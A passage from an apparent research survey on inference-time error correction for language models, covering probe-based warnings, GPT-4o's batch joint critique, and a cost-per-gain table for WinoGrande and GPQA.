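Outsiders could get a similar warning for a closed model by running its answers through an open model and applying a probe to the open model, as Tan and colleagues did. This method might work less well if the closed model is stronger than the open one.

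*Batch-of-Thought* measures selective correction without search. GPT-4o answers four or eight questions, then reads all the answers together and sends back only the doubtful ones with a critique. In one batch, two questions about the same story asked who knew that vaccines don't cause autism and who believed that they do. GPT-4o had answered "Mary" to both, and detected the contradiction only when it read the answers together.

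The costs below cover all 1,267 WinoGrande and 448 GPQA questions. The last column is the extra cost, compared with one plain answer per question, divided by the number of additional right answers.

| System | WinoGrande | GPQA | Cost per additional right answer (WinoGrande, GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.2%, $1.92 | 43.9%, $2.28 | – |
| Vote over three answers | 87.0%, $5.71 | 41.4%, $6.75 | No gain |
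| Separate critique of each answer | 87.9%, $5.97 | 45.9%, $7.46 | $0.46, $0.58 |
| Vote over three critique runs | 88.9%, $23.52 | 46.7%, $34.21 | $1.03, $2.59 |
| Joint critique of a batch | 89.0%, $3.51 | 48.8%, $5.17 | $0.07, $0.13 |

The joint critique was the most accurate and the cheapest of the corrections that helped. It sends the instructions once per batch and leads to fewer unnecessary retries. Each gain is only 9 to 23 answers, so the exact prices are uncertain. The joint critique also failed in some of the same cases as the separate critique. On the spam test, it lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score from 94.6% with no critique to 91.9%.

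Combining methods usually adds less than the sum of their separate gains, because they often fix the same errors. In the radiology test, retrieved passages added 1.5 points, voting added 0.7, and the two together added 1.9. Inference-Time Intervention added about 13 points on TruthfulQA on its own, but only 1.9 when the prompt already contained worked examples.
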